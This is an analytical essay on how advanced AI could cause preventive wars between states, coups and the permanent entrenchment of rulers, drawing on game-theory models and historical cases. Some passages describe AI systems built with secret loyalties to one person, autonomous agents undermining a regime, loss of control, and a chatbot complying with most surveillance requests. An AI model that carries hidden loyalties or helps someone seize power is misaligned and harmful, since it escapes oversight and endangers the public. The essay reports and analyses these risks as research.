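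Fearon objects to assuming that AI could do anything physics allows. If it could, no defence would be adequate, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere. Racing to build it would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. He prefers to ask what a superintelligence could not do. For example, it could not predict a general's private coin toss, because it would not have the information. It also could not foresee exactly how the thousands of human and mechanical steps in a nuclear attack would turn out.

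To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons, all at about the same time. If the rival has 200 weapons and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the attacker has only a 13 percent chance of destroying them all. The attacker also wouldn't know these figures, because nobody can test such an attack at full scale. The rival could meanwhile add decoys or hide weapons on the seabed or inside the attacker's own country.

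A cyberattack on the rival's command system might disable many weapons at once, in which case the 13 percent figure would be too low. Fearon answers that states can isolate these systems from outside networks much more thoroughly than they do now. The damage would also probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival recovered. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash the people in charge, though he suspects that nuclear weapons would then be far from the worst problem.

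Fearon thinks a perfect defence against nuclear attack is even less likely than a perfect first strike. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys make the defender's job much harder. Even if AI made a missile shield perfect, a rival could smuggle in small bombs the way traffickers smuggle drugs.

Invading a country whose nuclear force can survive an attack is dangerous, however rich the invader becomes. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, or 7 percent of America's, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. America's much larger arsenal has not noticeably helped it make North Korea stop developing those weapons. Fearon compares ordinary war to wrestling, where the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the prize. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher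 risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid a richer one.

Destructive weapons also make a shift in the odds matter less. Suppose a war would destroy 95 percent of the prize. At even odds, war is worth 0.025 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives A between 0.025 and 0.975. If AI raises A's chance of winning to 0.8, that range moves only slightly, to 0.04–0.99. If war destroyed just a fifth of the prize, the same shift would move the range from 0.40–0.60 to 0.64–0.84.

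Fearon therefore considers both sudden "wonder weapons" and a change in the global balance of power too unlikely to justify attacking a rival's AI projects or an intensive arms race. He worries more about AI helping individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons. He accepts that AI could make a first strike somewhat more tempting, which might lead to more arms racing and greater fear in a crisis. AI could also help an attacker seize territory that the defender would not risk a nuclear war to keep.

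### Losses that nuclear weapons do not prevent

Fearon's argument is convincing about invasion, but a state can lose a great deal without being invaded. B's nuclear weapons protect its survival much better than they protect its current half of the prize. If a nuclear war would destroy 95 percent of the prize, A could hold anywhere from a tenth to nine-tenths of it without either side preferring to fight.

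Suppose AI made A's economy ten times as large as B's. A could then win over B's allies, control the technology that B needs, and set the terms of trade. B could threaten nuclear war over any one of these, but A would have little reason to believe the threat. Fearon showed that a stronger side can take a little at a time without provoking a war. He writes that nuclear states can resist coercion on "truly vital interests", and much of what a country cares about falls outside that category.

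A lead in AI might also let one state subordinate others politically. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who wrote another chapter of the collection, notes that some AGI advocates expect it to provide tools for manipulating other countries' political systems. Fearon calls it fanciful to expect AI to persuade large majorities of whatever its owner wants. He thinks AI propaganda is more likely to spread distrust, which would weaken a country without putting anyone else in control of it.

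These losses could be large and permanent, but they are a poor reason to start a nuclear war. Suppose B has a discount factor of 0.95 and expects A to take everything from next year. If war today would destroy 95 percent of the prize, fighting is worth 0.025 a year to B, while waiting gives B one last good year, equivalent to 0.05 a year. B would choose war only if it expected war to destroy less than 90 percent of the prize. The case for attacking therefore depends on B believing that it can strike without starting an all-out war.

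Fearon's point about untested plans also gives A more reason to hold back than it gives A's rivals to feel safe. Before attacking, A would need to be almost certain of destroying all of B's weapons. But B might be frightened by even a 5 percent chance that its weapons no longer worked, and it could not test this either. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that a state in this position may feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first". Building more submarines or mobile launchers would be much safer, if B had time.

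### How long a lead would last

Katzke and Futerman think that gradual progress in AI probably would not produce a decisive military advantage, because other states could develop and adopt AI quickly enough to keep up. Jacob Stokes reaches a related conclusion in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. He argues that a state that builds AGI will not automatically dominate others, because it first has to use AGI to gain wealth, power and influence, which may sometimes prove unworkable.

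A state that invented a better weapon would still have to build factories and train soldiers. Mueller wrote in 2025 that he did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and that economies and armies would then need more than a few years to integrate it widely. AI's progress since then makes his date for AGI look late, but his point about integration still holds. AI might speed up weapon design much more than factory construction or the training of soldiers.

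Rivals could use that time to steal technology they could not develop themselves. Katzke and Futerman point out that even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, leaked key information to the Soviet Union. They think spying could let China keep pace with an American superintelligence project, but that preventing it would give China more reason to attack.

The best reason to expect a lasting lead is that AI may take over AI research. A country that was slightly ahead could then use its better AI to pull further ahead, and the gap might grow faster than spies or competitors could close it. But a rival can deter an attack without equally good AI, as long as enough of its weapons can survive the attack, so even a lead that grows every year may not become a decisive strategic advantage.

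A temporary lead can be dangerous too. In the running example, A went to war to lock in its gains before its advantage disappeared. Burdette and Demelash (2025) reach a similar conclusion after analysing three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They judge that the probability of preventive war over AGI is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. If they are right, China has to worry about an attack from a United States that is already ahead, as well as about the peacetime consequences of that lead.

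### Whether rivals would get a warning

Katzke and Futerman think China would probably notice an American superintelligence project, because it could monitor the project's energy use, buildings, supply chains and researchers. But it is much easier to detect a project than to know how close it is to success. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND analyst, doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. There is also no obvious threshold at which to attack. Satellite images can help a government estimate the size of a data centre, but they don't show what algorithms are running inside it. Iran's nuclear programme presented outsiders with a similar problem.

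The pace of AI progress makes it harder for all five premises to be true together. If AI improves gradually, rivals get plenty of warning, but they also have time to catch up. If it improves in a sudden leap, the leader may gain overwhelming power before rivals realise that they should have attacked. The argument is strongest when progress is too fast for rivals to match but slow enough for them to see. A frightened government may also attack early because it doesn't expect to recognise the last safe moment.

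Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the collection that the long, ambiguous period before AGI is the most dangerous, because states may misjudge each other's progress and aims. She suggests a faster, more transparent race could be safer. Brundage disagrees, because racing encourages companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. Transparency would help with hidden information, but speed could make the commitment problem worse. In Powell's model, war follows when the rising side gains too much in a single period, so the same rise is more dangerous when it happens faster.

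### Whether an attack could work

The same essay argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Iran showed that data centres are vulnerable when it bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it hit a few buildings in small countries nearby, during a war that had other causes. Crippling the AI industry of a large nuclear power would be a much bigger task.

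Mueller points out that an attacker has less drastic options, including cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination. These may be hard to trace, and so harder to deter by threatening retaliation. But attacks small enough to hide may do less damage. A state might delay a rival this way, but it would have to keep attacking to stop it for good.

Katzke and Futerman expect that extreme security to protect an AI project's secrets would require concentrating the work in fewer places, leaving it more vulnerable to a single attack. Spreading out and duplicating data centres would reduce that danger, but it would cost more and might slow the research. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the American AI industry more resilient, even though this isn't a strategy for winning the race.

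According to Katzke and Futerman, the United States could race to build superintelligence without a significant risk of great-power war only if its rivals did not understand what the technology would mean, did not know how close the United States was to building it, or thought they had a good enough chance of winning. This list is incomplete, since a rival might understand the danger and still hold back because an attack would fail or lead to nuclear war. Mueller adds that China might be content to wait for the Americans to build AGI, then copy it and try to put it to better use.

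### Why a promise might not be enough

The leader might sincerely want to share the benefits of AI, and it would have plenty to share. If AI raised the yearly yield of the prize from 1 to 10, a 5 percent share would still give B its present 0.50. A would get the other 9.50, and both sides would avoid a war.

A would have to make the promise before it became overwhelmingly strong and keep it afterwards. With a decisive strategic advantage, A could dominate the countries that might otherwise punish it for breaking its word, so B would depend entirely on A's goodwill. B would also have to trust every later government in A.

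If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, B could still enforce the most important parts of a deal, because A could not destroy B without risking its own cities. Enforcing a promise to share wealth would be harder, since few governments would risk nuclear war because a rival had paid too little. Unless A could find a better guarantee, its promises about B's survival would be more believable than its promises about B's prosperity.

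### What leaders would have to believe

Burdette and Demelash use four variables to assess the risk of attack: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable (quoted in Clark, 2025, *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research). Conflict here can mean war or excessive demands from a stronger rival.

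Suppose B gets 0.50 a year now but would keep only 0.10 if A built superintelligence. A limited strike has a 50 percent chance of stopping A. Whether or not it works, it has a 20 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that leaves B with nothing. If the shift is coming, striking is worth 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.24 to B, and waiting is worth 0.10. If it isn't coming, striking is worth 0.40 and waiting 0.50. B therefore strikes if it thinks there is more than about a 42 percent chance that the shift is coming. The table changes one assumption at a time to show how much each can matter.

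| What B believes | Probability of the shift above which B strikes |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 42% |
| B would keep 0.30 after the shift | 83% |
| A strike has only a 20% chance of working | 69% |
| A strike has a 50% chance of starting a nuclear war | 83% |
| Waiting also carries a 15% chance of nuclear war | 14% |

In the last row, B thinks a nuclear war may happen even if it waits. Striking therefore adds much less to the risk, and a fairly small suspicion about A's AI is enough to make an attack seem worthwhile to B. No government knows these probabilities, but the example suggests that a long-standing fear of war may matter as much as developments in AI.

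Burdette and Demelash find that the danger of preventive attack is greatest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect change to be rapid and whoever gets AGI first to keep a lasting advantage. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, another version of their paper, gives the same low overall estimate of the risk. That estimate is a judgment based on scenarios, since no state has yet gone to war over AGI.

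These beliefs could lead to an attack even if they were false. The numbers in the example are B's expectations, so B would make the same decision even if A's project were about to fail. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of a nuclear programme that no longer existed. Mueller therefore thinks that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than the actual rate of progress or its consequences. Even if Fearon's argument is correct, the leaders of a frightened country might still start a war if they did not accept it.

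Clark notes that warning governments how powerful AI may become could make a preventive attack more likely, though he thinks most people would find it crazy not to tell them. Leaders who are told that AGI will let its owner dominate the world should also be told why nuclear deterrence might survive and how easily a strike could fail.

### Games and exercises

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. Exactly one builds AGI first and gets the larger payoff. If either speeds up, both incur a penalty, which represents dangers such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons and conflict between great powers.

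Suppose the winner gets 100 and the loser 20, and that a country which speeds up alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent, a gain of 0.25 × 80 = 20. If the shared harm is less than 20, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each speeds up whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. If the harm is more than 20, each prefers to go slowly if it expects the other to, and to speed up if it expects the other to speed up, so mutual trust is enough for them to cooperate.

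In another version, the countries choose a pace and keep to it, earning something from ordinary AI progress in each round until AGI arrives. Suppose the shared cost is 10, so a country that speeds up alone gains 10 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, cooperation lasts only if going slowly earns a country at least 1.1 more per round before then than speeding up alone would. If the chance is 50 percent, the difference must be at least 10. Restraint may therefore be easiest to arrange while AGI still seems far away.

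Katzke and Futerman believe that countries racing to superintelligence would need only trust in each other to cooperate, because war, loss of control and the concentration of power would be so harmful. They also show why a state might race anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers a dominant China as bad as losing control, it will build. Whether states can cooperate therefore depends on how large these risks are, which nobody has measured.

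The RAND model also assumes that the countries are alike and share the same beliefs about AGI. They can race but can't attack each other, so the model can't show when a country would attack. It does suggest that fear of an attack could help prevent a race, by adding to the dangers both countries face if they speed up. But both would have to recognise the danger of an attack, and a preventive attack is most likely when one country fears something that the other doesn't take seriously.

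Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, does let the United States and China sabotage each other. In his first game, their economies would grow most if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. Adding AI-enabled wonder weapons, preemptive strikes or repeated play makes the rivalry worse, even though repetition often helps rivals cooperate. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once he includes cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control. In both his model and the RAND one, large enough shared dangers can make restraint worthwhile.

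Exercises with human players give less clear-cut results. Katzke and Futerman cite a tabletop game about an AI race in which countries that fell behind regularly fought the leader. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise in which participants advised the American president during an AI crisis. In both cases the players respond to an invented crisis, with no lives at stake. The exercises show how people might come to choose an attack, but they are very weak evidence of how often real governments would order one.

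### American and Chinese expectations in 2026

Chinese leaders may not share the American view of AGI. In August 2026, CNAS described China's approach as messy and still developing. AGI was moving up the government's list of AI priorities, but it was not the guiding goal of China's AI community, as it was in Silicon Valley, and might never be. This lowers the immediate risk of a Chinese attack, since a government that does not expect AGI to decide the future has little reason to fight over it. Chinese leaders' views could change quickly if AI started to transform the American economy or armed forces.

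The two governments' leaders also discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and told their representatives to set up a channel for further discussions. Stokes recommended putting AGI on the agenda. He also recommended an exercise in which officials would work out when and how to intervene against a Chinese AGI project. He wanted the United States to be ready to steal the technology if China built AGI first.

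According to press coverage, Stokes wrote that if China made a surprise breakthrough and was close to AGI or had already achieved it, the United States should consider extreme measures, including military strikes on the data centres that trained and ran the Chinese system. The published summary of recommendations includes the exercise but does not mention strikes. The two accounts are compatible, because an exercise is a way to consider strikes without deciding to launch them, but it would be wrong to say that CNAS called for bombing China.

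The United States is an obvious candidate to strike in this scenario, because it had led the world in frontier AI and would suddenly face losing that position. Planning for that possibility may be prudent, especially if it shows officials how badly a strike could go. But Chinese officials can also read American think-tank reports, and, as Shue argued about striking first in general, a state that expects its rival to attack has more reason to attack first.

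## Groups that expect a ruler to become unremovable

A general who expects to lose his command next year is in much the same position as B. He has tanks and loyal officers now but will have neither then, and no court can make the ruler keep a promise to spare him. Powell pointed out that coups, revolutions and civil wars can all have this structure, because the side that is temporarily weak cannot concede enough at once and nobody expects it to keep making concessions once it is strong.

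A ruler is entrenched when elections, elites, soldiers and revolt can no longer remove him. When a group expects entrenchment, the ruler is the rising side and the people who can still remove him are the declining side.

### Why a promise to share wealth may not prevent a revolt

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a rich elite may stage a coup during a downturn, and the poor may revolt when the rich govern. The poor would lose too much by revolting in normal years, but revolt becomes worthwhile in a crisis. The rich can offer generous transfers during the crisis, but they have no reason to continue them afterwards.

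In a simplified version, suppose a country produces 1 a year and the poor normally get 0.20 of it. Revolting in a crisis would be worth 0.60 a year to them from then on. The rich can hand over the whole 1 in a crisis year, but the poor then go back to 0.20 until the next crisis. If crises come one year in ten and the discount factor is 0.95, the offer is worth 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.20) = 0.316 a year, which is less than 0.60, so the poor do better to revolt.

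The rich can avoid this by giving the poor the vote. If the poor expect 0.65 a year from setting taxes themselves, they will accept, and the rich keep 0.35 instead of losing everything. The rich give up power because nobody would believe a promise about how they would use it. The transfer may not last, and Powell notes that a country in this model can swing between democracy and dictatorship.

Frequent crises make the original promise more believable. If crises came every other year, the offer would be worth 0.62, and the poor would not revolt. But if the rich were about to acquire a technology that prevented every future revolt, the same offer would be worth only 0.24. In this model, the prospect of an unremovable ruler changes behaviour most in a country where people have kept their rulers generous by threatening unrest.

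### The American South in 1860

In *Political Stability and Civil War* (1998), the political scientist Barry Weingast applied similar reasoning to the American Civil War. Until 1850 the United States had equal numbers of free and slave states, so the slave states could block any law in the Senate. By 1860 there were 18 free states and 15 slave states. That November Abraham Lincoln won the presidency for the Republicans, who wanted to keep slavery out of the western territories. He promised to leave slavery alone where it already existed. But more free states would join the Union, and later governments might be strong enough to break his promise. Seven slave states seceded before he took office.

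The main objection is that the danger was distant and gradual. Alexander Stephens, later the Confederacy's vice president, told Georgia's legislature in November 1860 that Lincoln would be powerless because his opponents had majorities in both houses of Congress. Abolishing slavery by constitutional amendment required three-quarters of the states, so it would have taken 45 free states to outvote the 15 slave states. The slave states gave up these protections by seceding. Slaveholders also feared slower threats, such as federal appointments that would build an antislavery party in the South, but a slow decline leaves more time to bargain.

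Weingast's argument explains why Lincoln's promise failed to reassure slaveholders better than it explains why they seceded that winter. It also doesn't justify the slaveholders, who feared losing the power to keep nearly four million people enslaved, people who had no part in the bargain.

### The Serbs of Croatia in 1991

Serbs made up about 12 percent of Croatia's population when Croatian nationalists won the elections of 1990. That August, Serbs in the Krajina region began campaigning for autonomy, and their militias blocked roads. Croatia declared independence from Yugoslavia in June 1991, and a full-scale war followed.

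Fearon argued in *Commitment Problems and the Spread of Ethnic Conflict* (1998) that the Serb minority's war in Croatia was close to a preventive war. Croatia was only beginning to build an army. Once it had one, along with firm control of the police and courts, the Serbs would depend on the majority's goodwill. The government could promise them equal rights, but nobody could make a later government keep the promise. The Serbs also remembered that a Croatian fascist state had murdered hundreds of thousands of Serbs during the Second World War.

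However, the Krajina Serbs did not decide on their own. *Nationalism and Federalism in Yugoslavia, 1962-1991* describes how weapons from the Yugoslav army reached Serbs in Croatia, who formed militias. These weapons made fighting early look more attractive, and the people who supplied them had their own aims. Russians in Estonia and Latvia, who made up about a third of the population, also found themselves in new states whose promises they had reason to doubt, but they did not go to war. A commitment problem may therefore have been necessary for the Croatian war, but it was probably not sufficient.

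*The Rationality of Fear*, by Rui de Figueiredo and Barry Weingast, puts more weight on hidden information. In this account, Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, had an insecure hold on power and told Serbs that the Croats were dangerous. Ordinary Serbs could not tell who was causing the tension, so the Croatian government's actions seemed to confirm what he said. Suppose a Serb thought there was a 10 percent chance that the government meant serious harm, then saw it do something three times as likely from a dangerous government as from a harmless one. The estimate should rise to 25 percent, which may be enough to justify fighting if the feared harm is mass murder.

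In 1995 Croatia retook the Krajina, and most of the Serbs there fled. Their fear of a stronger Croatian state had come true, but only after a war in which Serb forces had driven out Croats. Nobody can say how Croatia would have treated them if they had not rebelled.

### Why rulers purge when they are safe

A ruler may have the same motive to act early. Officers who are too divided to overthrow him this year may be able to do it later, so he has reason to remove them while they are weak.

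A purge can provoke the coup it is meant to prevent. In 1971 Uganda's president, Milton Obote, tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, and Amin overthrew him. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, and the army took over the country within 17 hours. Sudduth (2016) argued in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that rulers should therefore purge when a coup is unlikely to succeed, whereas many scholars assume that dictators purge when they most fear one.

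In her model, officers compare their chance of a successful coup today with their chance later. Suppose a coup would have a 20 percent chance of success today, but the officers expect to recover and have a 50 percent chance next year. The ruler can dismiss enough of them to keep next year's chance at 20 percent. They would gain nothing by attacking now, so they accept the purge. If he dismissed any more, they would do better to attack now.

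Sudduth tested the argument on 438 leaders of 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. Leaders who had taken power in a coup were at low risk of another one at first, probably because the first coup had just shown that they had enough armed supporters. They were also most likely to purge during this period, and their victims included people who had helped them win. They purged significantly more than other leaders for about the first six years. Sudduth excluded purges of officers who had fought against them in the coup, so revenge alone does not explain the pattern.

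Sudduth also found that leaders purged more often, and removed more senior officers, when the risk of a coup was below the usual level for their country. This result is not fully independent of the first, because her estimates of coup risk depend partly on whether a leader came to power in a coup and how long ago. She also could not observe what leaders believed about the risk. The data are good evidence that leaders purge when they have the opportunity, but not that every purge is a response to fear of future decline.

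A later dataset, *Purging Militaries*, records 1,007 purges by 566 leaders between 1965 and 2005. In most regions, an authoritarian country had about a one-in-four chance of at least one purge in a given year. Sudduth counted purges in only about one in ten of the years that the leaders she studied were in office. Her rate is lower partly because the newer dataset also includes dismissals for crime or incompetence.

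War on the Rocks connects this research to Chinese leader Xi Jinping's removal of General Zhang Youxia, whom observers had regarded as a close ally. Zhang's reputation for competence may have made him dangerous to keep, but Xi's motive remains unclear.

A purge rarely solves the ruler's problem permanently, because he has to give the dismissed general's troops to somebody else, who may eventually become just as dangerous.

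### How AI could remove the need for people who can refuse

AI might let a ruler stop depending on generals and soldiers. Powell did not specify what causes large, rapid shifts in power, and automating the security forces is one possible cause.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways people can restrain a government by force. The police and army can overthrow it, or stand aside while others do, and the population can revolt. AI could weaken both by replacing soldiers and detecting unrest early enough to stop it.

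Suppose a ruler falls if people refuse to do 30 percent of his security force's work. If people do all the work, three in ten of them must refuse to bring him down. If machines do half of it, six in ten of the remaining people must refuse. If machines do more than 70 percent, the ruler survives even if all the remaining people refuse. Steady automation can therefore end the soldiers' power to remove him at a definite point, though nobody may know where that point is.

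A ruler who no longer needs soldiers can also stop rewarding supporters. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) argued that leaders normally have to reward the people who keep them in office, but might not need to if they could automate oppression cheaply. The generals and party chiefs who now share power with a dictator could lose their leverage, as could the rest of the population.

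*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, analyses how a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could deploy AI systems loyal only to him. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve the state. A few people, perhaps at one AI company, could also have sole access to systems exceptionally good at weapons design, strategy or hacking. An elected leader or a company executive, as well as a dictator, might therefore use AI to escape existing limits on their power.

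Entrenchment lasts only if the replacements for human soldiers also stay loyal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. This would remove one of the oldest reasons to expect a dictatorship to end, which is that its supporters change their minds or die and others take their place.

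However, someone still has to control the machines. Engineers maintain them, suppliers provide chips and power, and the ruler will eventually die unless medicine can prevent it. The official who holds the passwords could become as dangerous to the ruler as the general he replaced. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because autonomous AI agents could undermine the regime without being deterred by threats of punishment, and automation would leave more citizens unemployed and angry. That argument depends on regimes failing to control their AI systems, contrary to what the case for entrenchment assumes. One ruler could also fall while the machines keep the regime in power under someone else.

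### What the evidence on AI and repression covers

AI surveillance is already in wide use. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces the development and use of six AI systems for surveillance, policing or military targeting in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. It found features that could support authoritarian practices in all six countries, including weak rules against misuse and human reviewers who did not follow the procedures meant to make them a safeguard. The study relies on public information about partly secret systems and does not measure whether any of them made a government harder to remove.

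The best direct evidence concerns facial recognition in China. Martin Beraja and co-authors found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites research finding that firms with government surveillance contracts increased their total software production by almost half. Government spending on repression may therefore help fund the development of better tools for it. But preventing local protests is much easier than preventing the removal of a national government, and these systems still depended on human police.

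The University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power* describes a study by Jacob Gerner Hariri and Asger Mose Wingender of 29 military technologies between 1820 and 2010. Autocracies with the most advanced weapons were about 1.3 percentage points less likely each year to become democratic than those with the least advanced. If the annual chance fell from 2 percent to 0.7 percent, the chance of a transition within 20 years would fall from 33 to 13 percent. This effect is large but far from enough to make a ruler unremovable, and all these weapons needed people to operate them.

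Economists have begun to model the link between automation and revolt. In Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr's *Automation and Repression* (2026), a revolt succeeds if enough workers join, but no worker knows exactly how many are enough. A worker who stays at home keeps a wage w. Joining costs c and brings a benefit b only if the revolt succeeds. Given these payoffs, a revolt succeeds if the required share of potential rebels is below 1 − (w + c)/b.

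With a wage of 3, a cost of 1 and a benefit of 10, a revolt succeeds if it needs fewer than 60 percent of potential rebels. The benefit grows with capital owners' income. If automation lowers the wage to 2 and raises the benefit to 15, the threshold rises to 80 percent, so stronger governments can fall.

A government that represents capital owners can respond by sharing more income or by repressing the workers. The transfers needed to prevent a revolt grow as automation advances, but repression costs a fixed share of output. If repression costs 10 percent of output, the government will choose transfers when they cost 6 percent and repression when they would cost 14 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the economy tends towards repression in the long run unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive. If the country starts as a democracy, growing automation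 eventually leads the owners to support a coup.

This is theory, and it assumes a government that cares only about owners. In practice, Mexico repressed miners who feared losing their jobs to machines, while American authorities looked for ways to compensate workers after the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943. The basic model also leaves out the preventive motive, because its workers compare their present wage with the benefits of a revolt and do not consider that they may never get another chance.

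### Whether people would act early

No coup, revolt or foreign intervention is known to have begun because people expected AI to make a ruler unremovable, so any forecast has to rest on models and on cases with other causes.

Officers have the clearest reason to act early, and they have weapons. In Sudduth's model, they tolerate a purge because they expect their strength to recover. If machines are about to replace them, they cannot expect that recovery. A coup with a 20 percent chance of success today would be better for them than one with a 5 percent chance next year. The ruler might still buy them off, unless the shift in power is too large and rapid.

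Armies facing ordinary reform have been in a similar position. According to NBER's *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, new democracies are most vulnerable to a coup when they are too weak to reform the army at once but cannot promise not to do it later. A government that announced a plan to replace soldiers over ten years might create this problem. But Debs and Monteiro's model suggests that if the officers can see the replacements coming, the threat of a coup might stop the ruler from buying them. Secretly loyal AI systems would undermine that threat.

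Even a large group with a strong common motive may not act. A citizen who joins an early revolt risks prison or death and has almost no effect on the outcome, but would benefit from a free country even without taking part. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, people join because taking part in a successful revolt is rewarding in itself. Fear of entrenchment gives the group a reason to revolt, but it gives any one person much less reason to go first. Surveillance worsens the problem by making it harder to find out who else would join. Powerful insiders can also fail to act. *Strong elites, weak resistance* (2026) starts from the puzzle that ruling coalitions often let a dictator take power from them even when they could resist.

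They also have to agree on when to act. Surveillance and automated policing will probably arrive through many small purchases, each with an ordinary justification such as fighting crime or controlling the border. In the example with the 30 percent threshold, moving from 69 to 71 percent automation makes the ruler unremovable, but from the outside it would look like any other upgrade. This uncertainty may lead a few people to act too early, but it probably leads many more to wait too long.

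Most purchases of surveillance technology do not mean that a leader plans to entrench himself. If one in ten leaders who bought such a system had that plan, overthrowing all of them would be wrong nine times out of ten. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats the breakdown of democratic institutions under human-level AI as a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome. A small risk of permanent dictatorship is worth serious effort to prevent, but a coup is not a sensible precaution against it.

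A coup may also create the danger it is meant to prevent, because its leaders would take over the same machines. In Sudduth's data, rulers who come to power in a coup tend to purge early, and they purge their own supporters too. *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (Goldring and Matthews 2023) also starts from the finding that dictators purge military elites after coups.

Suppose a ruler has a 40 percent chance of entrenching himself if nobody acts. A coup would succeed half the time, and its leaders would then also have a 40 percent chance of entrenching themselves. If it failed, the ruler would arrest his remaining opponents and his chance would rise to 70 percent. A coup attempt would therefore raise the overall risk of entrenchment to 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 55 percent. It would reduce the risk only if the coup's leaders had less than a 10 percent chance of entrenching themselves. Most plotters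 would claim their chance is that low, but there is little reason to believe them.

Foreign governments have even less reason to intervene early. They would have to fight a war that mostly benefited the country's own people, unless the new regime also threatened its neighbours. If the country had nuclear weapons, they would also be risking their own cities. They are more likely to quietly supply money or weapons to a domestic group, which could make a premature revolt look easier than it was, as the Yugoslav army's weapons may have done in Croatia.

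A coup over AI by threatened officers in a weak dictatorship therefore seems more plausible than a mass revolt or foreign invasion. Even in such a coup, AI would probably be only one of several grievances, and historians might struggle to tell how much it had mattered.

### Lawful resistance before it is too late

People who expect to lose their leverage can use it without violence. Voters can elect a legislature that bans fully automated policing, courts can block unlawful surveillance, and workers can strike while the economy still needs them. Soldiers can refuse unlawful orders while the ruler still needs soldiers. These methods become less effective if people wait until machines have replaced them, so the argument for acting early applies to peaceful methods too.

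Unnecessary lawful resistance is also much less harmful than an unnecessary civil war, which nobody can undo. A legislature can repeal a limit on police robots if it proves unnecessary, so lawful resistance requires much weaker evidence about the ruler's intentions. A rule against giving one person sole control of an automated army makes sense even if the present leader is honest, because the next one may not be.

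Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend measures of this kind, including auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and making sure no single person controls the most powerful ones. Designers could also build systems to refuse orders that help someone seize power, which would replace part of the check that human soldiers now provide. Current systems do not refuse reliably enough for that. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) found that the chatbot complied with 91.7 percent of requests in a set of 12 prompts that combined several kinds of surveillance, and one answer described how a government could weaken a protest movement. The test was small and covered written advice, not control over weapons.

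Lawful resistance can fail, especially where the ruler already controls the courts and elections. He may also call it a coup and use it as an excuse for a purge he already wanted. In many dictatorships, strikes and peaceful protests are illegal, so even nonviolent opponents have to break the law. Peaceful resistance still has an important advantage over a coup, because it does not put a new group of armed men in charge of the surveillance system.

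## Threats of sabotage and promises of restraint

There are two main proposals for keeping the peace if AI puts two countries in the position of A and B. Under one, each country threatens to damage any project that could put its rival permanently ahead. Under the other, the leading country accepts limits on how it can use its lead, so that waiting is safe enough for its rivals.

A threat of sabotage or a promise of restraint can help by making the shift in power smaller or slower, increasing what an attacker would lose, revealing hidden information, or letting the rising side bind itself. Revealing information would not be enough for A and B, because they have no secrets from each other.

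### How mutual sabotage would work

Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect that if one state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. States that expect this should be deterred from trying. The possible responses escalate from covert operations that spoil a model's training to physical damage to data centres. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, also mentions strikes on the energy supply.

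The main trigger for sabotage would be what MAIM's supporters call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into one that no rival could close.

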